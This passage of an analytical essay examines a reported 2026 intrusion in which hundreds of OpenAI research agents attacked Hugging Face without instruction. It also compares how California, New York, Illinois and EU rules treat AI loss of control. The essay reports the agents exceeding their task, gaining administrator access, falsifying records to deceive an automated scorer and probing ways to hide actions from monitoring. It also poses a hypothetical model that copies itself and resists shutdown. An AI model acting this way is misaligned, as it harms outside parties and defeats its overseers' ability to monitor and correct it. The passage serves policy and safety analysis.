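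Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the breach to its own systems only on 20 July, after a separate alert about them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then stopped the tests. It shut down nearly all versions of the research model by 23 July and the last one on 29 July.

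The four tests for sorting a hazard give mixed results here, as they did for the water company. The harm was old, because computer-crime laws were written to prevent unauthorised access. The baseline again depends on how broadly one describes the event. No regulator had set a tolerance for an operator that does not know what its agents are doing. The actor was new, though people were closer to the decision than in the imagined case. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had removed their safeguards, but it had not told them to hack Hugging Face.

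Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. It fits the European definition because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, but not the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and used it once it knew what was happening. For most of July, the company lacked oversight more than it lacked the power to stop the agents. But by 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, so a longer delay might have made them harder to stop.

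On Apollo Research's scale, the intrusion belongs in the lowest degree, deviation, which requires that the damage stay below $1.4 billion and that the event be easy to contain. The known losses are some private code and data, the cost of the investigations and the work of rebuilding systems, which are very unlikely to come near $1.4 billion. It is less certain that the event was easy to contain. Hugging Face ended the attack within three days, but OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure. Even so, it is hard to call the intrusion a bounded loss of control, because that requires great damage.

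Apollo's researchers exclude deviation, so they would not count the intrusion as a loss of control. They excluded it for lack of concrete examples, but the intrusion is now one. Their scale also measures damage in money, so it does not capture the most unusual feature of the event, that hundreds of agents organised an attack without instructions.

### Strictness or leniency?

The harm is most obviously comparable to that of ordinary hacking, and the law has no acceptable number of break-ins. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he argued for strictness by saying AI should follow the same rule as other products. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), he said the rule is the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

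A defender of OpenAI could instead compare the company to a firm of human penetration testers. Such testers sometimes attack the wrong network or damage a system through carelessness. Their firm may have to pay for the damage and may lose clients, but governments do not respond by halting the development of testing tools. If OpenAI was careless in the same way, halting AI development would be far harsher than anything those firms face for the same mistake.

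This is a good argument about the damage, which was no worse than a careless firm might cause, but a weaker one about the risk of it happening again. A firm can dismiss the one employee who ignored the limits of an assignment and keep the colleagues who would have refused. Copies of an AI model have the same training, and in this incident nearly all the agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined in. The case is closer to a design fault in an aircraft, where regulators may ground every plane of that type while other types keep flying. OpenAI's first response was similar. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

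OpenAI's later pauses were broader. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this second halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. The halt lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI set agents to attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October.

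OpenAI imposed these pauses on itself, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The complaint that regulators punish AI more harshly than human carelessness therefore doesn't fit events so far. In aviation, a regulator decides when a grounded aircraft may fly again, but OpenAI alone decided when to end its pauses. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

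An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems also broke into places where they should not have been. But as with DNA suppliers, California could treat the companies equally either by dropping its case or by investigating the others too.

### Liability when nobody intended the act

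Computer-crime laws fit the event badly because they generally punish people who intentionally gain access without permission. OpenAI describes what its models did as "unintended", and nobody has produced evidence that an employee wanted the attack. A prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent.

Civil law does not always require such an intention. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's suit makes two claims. The first is unfair competition, which under state law includes misleading the public about how safely a company tests its products. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It can succeed on either claim without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted the company's agents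 to attack Hugging Face.

The two sides also disagree about how new the event was. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. These positions are the reverse of those in most disputes about new-risk bias, where the developer denies that its product poses a new kind of danger and the regulator argues that it does. They are reversed here because a company is less to blame for an event that nobody could have predicted.

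The alerts of June and July support the state on foreseeability, as do the events of May, when agents in training left messages for one another and gained access to the internet. OpenAI can reply that it repaired the flaw it found in July and that the agents then used a different, unknown one. It also says that the importance of the early signals is clearer in hindsight. That reply helps OpenAI on whether it should have found the second flaw, but less on whether it should have watched the agents more closely after the first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as an account of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

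American courts generally make people who keep wild animals or use explosives pay for the harm that results, even if they were careful, because care cannot make those activities safe. A court could apply this existing rule to tests of unguarded hacking agents. However, OpenAI's report says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If that is right, ordinary care might have prevented the intrusion, which weakens the case for applying the rule. But it also strengthens the charge that OpenAI was careless, since it ran the test without those guardrails.

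The penalties the state requests are small. It asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint, each defendant would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

Counting each of the 700 agents as a separate violation would raise this to $1.75 million. Neither sum would give a company of OpenAI's size much reason to test more carefully. The state also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

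Federal bodies have so far asked questions but not brought a case over the intrusion. Senator Josh Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" when he opened an inquiry in a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

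### What a few incidents can establish

Other events of this kind also occurred in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). California's complaint also cites non-public data that OpenAI's models took from Australian government websites in June, the same month as an incident involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

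These incidents show that AI agents can attack real outsiders without being told to, and that this has happened at more than one company. They don't show how often it happens, because calculating a rate would also require counting the times an agent could have attacked but didn't.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8 percent of runs contained at least one. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 4 to 15 percent, and the figure applies only to the models and tasks tested. The rate per run is more informative than the total of 19 actions, because an agent that has broken one rule may be more likely to break another in the same run.

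OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and it had made only 27 of them public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. A rate estimated from the public cases would have left out about two-thirds of the total. Even the full count is hard to interpret without the number of comparable runs. Eighty incidents would be 1 in 1,250 if there were 100,000 runs, but 1 in 125,000 if there were 10 million.

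For estimating a rate, the intrusion is also closer to one event than to 700, even though 700 agents took part. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so simple division suggests a participation rate between about 1 and 4 percent. But the agents joined because others had already started, and those that never found the message board had no chance to join.

The step from these incidents to a catastrophe is harder still. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the intrusion was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts it studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent made small false entries. This is direct evidence for the worry that an AI system may undermine its own assessment. But where the agents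 explained their reasons, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI, and METR found only small tests of the technique.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such an event should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that current training methods produce models that would do severe harm to reach a goal. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that such models would cause an intrusion like this one during a year of testing with 90 percent probability, and that models which merely cheat on tests would do so with 60 percent probability. The intrusion multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5:

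1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6

The probability rises from 10 to about 14 percent. The change is modest because both kinds of model could easily have behaved this way. It would have been much larger if the agents had gone on to do serious damage that did not help them pass the test, and smaller if they had stopped as soon as they recognised the target was out of bounds.

Researchers could learn more by testing what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants an investigation to answer, along with whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

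## How laws in California, New York and the European Union draw the line

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California and the European Union already had rules that mention loss of control over an AI model. New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. Each of these texts covers both old and new hazards, so the wording shows where lawmakers distinguished between them.

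### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

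- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons branch covers uplift. If a criminal directs a model through an attack on a bank and approves every step, a human has supervised the attack, so it probably falls outside all three branches, however much money the bank loses. The legislature in effect distinguished hacking by models from hacking by people, and left human hackers to the older computer-crime laws.

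### The exclusion for public information

SB 53 makes an exception for information that a model outputs if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose model. The exception reflects the argument that a model adds little risk by repeating what a library already offers. It uses the similarity of the information as a proxy for the similarity of the risk.

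Under the exclusion, a developer cannot use a competitor's model as the comparator, because the source must be something other than a foundation model. On this point it is stricter than the companies' competitor clauses. It is close to a pre-AI baseline, except that it expands as people publish more. The act also leaves a gap, because a developer might argue that a public forum becomes the source once somebody posts a chatbot's answer there. If that argument held, each model's answers could bring the next model's answers under the exclusion, and the risk could build up unnoticed, as it does when developers compare each release only with the one before.

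The exclusion also depends on the words "substantially similar form", which the act does not define. It clearly covers a model that recites a textbook page, but a model that gathers facts from thirty papers and arranges them into a plan for one user's laboratory has arguably changed their form, even if every fact was public. Zhang's study suggests that such help matters even to novices who have the internet, so a court's reading of the phrase could decide how much the weapons branch still covers.

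The consistency objection relies on people having accepted a risk, so it can't fully justify an exclusion that requires only that the information be accessible. A stolen weapon design on an anonymous website would qualify for the exclusion, even though no government has agreed to tolerate it.

The law has no equivalent exclusion for models that evade control. Its exception for public information is not limited to the weapons branch, but it covers information, and evading control is an action. A court would have good reason to reject the argument that the exception applies because AI agents act by outputting commands similar to those in any hacking manual. That argument would also excuse most cyberattacks by unsupervised agents, which the legislature plainly meant to cover.

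The act has two other exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the other covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Either might apply to an escape in unusual circumstances, but neither depends on a comparison with dangers that people already accept. The fact that computer worms have also spread beyond their makers' control does not excuse a model's escape under the act.

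### Do the shared limits contradict this reading?

The text therefore seems to contain a consistency rule for an old hazard and none for the new one. But the thresholds for deaths and damage are the same for every branch, which is evidence against reading too much into this difference. A pathogen that kills 60 people and an escaped model that kills 60 people both count, and neither counts if it kills 40. Human extinction falls into the same legal category as an accident with 51 serious injuries. The legislature could have set a lower threshold for loss of control if it had thought that hazard was worse in kind.

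However, the limits are compatible with the exclusion, because the limits measure the size of the harm and the exclusion concerns what the model contributed to it. The shared limits also provide a kind of consistency, since equal harm counts equally whether its source is new or old.

A better objection is that SB 53's exclusion of publicly available information is simply a rule about marginal risk, and that an escape needs no such rule because its baseline is zero. The two readings give different results when a model repeats public information to far more people than would otherwise have found it. A marginal-risk rule would count the risk the model adds, but SB 53 excludes it because the only test is whether the information was available. In that case the law treats the model as it treats a library, which satisfies the consistency objection.

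The exclusion may have been a political compromise rather than a matter of principle. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it was one of many changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Others removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers can rely on the exclusion's wording whatever the reason for it.

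Another part of SB 53 is stricter about loss of control than about weapons. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. A biological attack carried out with a model's help normally becomes reportable only as the result of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A developer may therefore have nothing to report if its model's help leads to 10 deaths from a toxin.

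### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The January text of the amendment replaced the core of the act with wording close to California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's definition therefore has the same three branches, limits and exclusion for public information.

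New York is stricter than California about procedure. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles Huber's screening but is closer to registering a company than to licensing a drug. The only contents the law requires in the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the regulator can ask for more.

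Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its engrossed version, the text as one chamber passed it, repeats the definition and the exclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely tracks the other two, though it adds a ban on local AI regulation. Its main new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such mandate in any state.

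Under the engrossed text, audits begin in 2028, and the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework tolerates too much risk, so a developer with very loose limits could pass the audit by staying within them.

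The laws of all three states mention loss of control, but none defines it. They list it as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. Their definition of catastrophic risk refers instead to evading control, and requires a risk of much greater harm. California also mentions loss of control in its legislative findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks. New York's matching finding refers only to "catastrophic risks" and gives no examples.

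California and New York come closest to regulating loss of control without harm by also requiring developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring. The deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also describe how they manage risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement covers research models that a company never releases, such as the one most responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

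### The European Code of Practice

The European rules put loss of control on the same list as the older hazards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, as its chairs explain in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under the code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

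The Code defines loss of control broadly, to cover any model that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down, and names possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes this list and reports that researchers disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm or only a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The American states mostly take the second view. The European definition mentions no injury or damage, and Stix and colleagues note that it does not require the loss to be irreversible.

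A developer that follows the Code must use a fixed sequence of steps to decide whether each risk is acceptable. It first writes a framework with its criteria for accepting a risk, including "tiers" of risk, and explains why they are suitable. It must settle this framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then identifies the risks, analyses them and applies the criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

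The European Commission lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. Setting the criteria first at least eases Koessler and colleagues' worry that developers will choose thresholds to suit the result. But a developer may later revise its framework if it records what it changed and why. The European AI Office receives the full framework, so it could see if the explanation is weak. Following the Code of Practice also doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act.

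The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data. In practice, this means only that developers should take account of trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. A critic could see new-risk bias in this, because new hazards tend to have the least data. The instruction may lengthen the list of dangers developers examine, but it does not lower the amount of danger they may accept, and under a separate principle scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

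Developers do not have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks under the Code gives these models their own heading within risk assessment.

This provision is another consistency rule, but it compares one AI model with another, so it can apply even to loss of control. A developer gets the relief if its new model is no more likely to resist shutdown than the approved predecessor, even though no older industry offers a comparison. The earlier model has passed an assessment, whereas a competitor clause allows comparison with a rival's model that lacks safeguards. The weakness is that if the developer misjudged the first model, perhaps because it behaved differently during testing,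 every comparison with that model repeats the mistake.

### Three invented events

Suppose a novice makes a toxin with a model's help and kills 60 people. The model's answers might closely match a published manual, or they might diagnose the novice's failed attempts in ways that no public source does. California and New York would treat these two cases differently because of the exclusion for publicly available information. Under the Code, the developer must assess weapons risks in both cases, though it can consider what the public literature already provides.

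If an AI agent attacked a power company without supervision and caused $1.2 billion in damage, the attack would fit the American definition, but it probably wouldn't if a criminal had directed each step. The European list includes cyber offence without making that distinction.

Finally, a model on sale in America and Europe copies itself to rented servers and does not stop when commanded to. Its engineers spend nine days and $40 million deleting every copy, but nobody is hurt.

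| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, answers match a manual | No report, because of the exclusion | Same | Developer must assess the risk in advance |
| Toxin, help from no public source | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Same duty to assess |
| Unsupervised attack on a power company | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Same duty to assess; report within 2 days if it affects critical infrastructure |
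| Nine-day escape, nobody hurt | No report, unless the deception rule applies | Same | Same duty to assess; any report depends on severity |

Illinois law would give the same results as New York's. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

The two approaches differ most on the escape. The American developer should still have considered evasion in advance if it could foresee a catastrophe, but its duty to report the escape depends on whether anyone was hurt or the model deceived its developer. In Europe, being unable to shut a model down for nine days is loss of control by definition.

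The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify under California's rules. Because it caused no known injuries and its losses were far below $1 billion, only the deception rule could make it reportable. The agents that falsified records seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that cheating on a test does not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Both arguments are plausible, which is a problem because the rule sets a 15-day deadline for reporting.

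### A duty to assess and a tolerance

Loss of control now has some regulatory precedent. In California and under the European Code, developers must look for it, explain how they manage it and report some of its consequences. It still has no stated tolerance, which would need to specify a likelihood as well as a severity. SB 53 sets a severity of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

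A developer could estimate a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an escape that kills 51 people, publish that estimate, follow a framework that permits the risk, and still meet its main duties under SB 53, though other laws might make it pay for the deaths. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Under the European Code, the same developer would also have to declare the risk acceptable and justify the criterion that allowed it. This is a heavier burden, but the developer would still set the number itself.

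California had considered going further with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have created a state board to issue guidance for preventing unreasonable risks. "Unreasonable" sets no numerical limit either, but a public body would have had to define it. After the veto, legislators chose to require disclosure instead. In its analysis, the committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue AI, which helps explain why legislators might require an assessment without setting a limit.

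None of the three jurisdictions sets an acceptable probability for loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks. For weapons, the exclusion for publicly available information at least lets a regulator compare a model's answers with a public source, but if a model escapes, the regulator has only the framework of the company that lost control of it.

Congress could still change or override these rules. Stix and colleagues describe a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than California does. It includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so it would cover a shopping agent that buys something without permission. The evaluation would provide an official estimate of likelihood, which the state laws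 lack, but someone would still have to decide what likelihood is too high.

When Illinois acted in July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The state laws include provisions for possible federal rules. New York's regulator may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, provided developers send the state copies of their reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. These clauses make it easier to comply with both state and federal rules, but they would not protect the state laws if Congress passed a weaker law and barred states from going beyond it.

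If the state laws survive, they may begin to fill the gap. California is due to publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These reports could become the first official record for estimating how often people lose control of AI models, which is the kind of evidence Casper and colleagues wanted from process rules. But the states generally count a loss of control only when it injures or kills someone, so the record might leave out the Hugging Face intrusion and most of the 80 or more cases that OpenAI reported to California.
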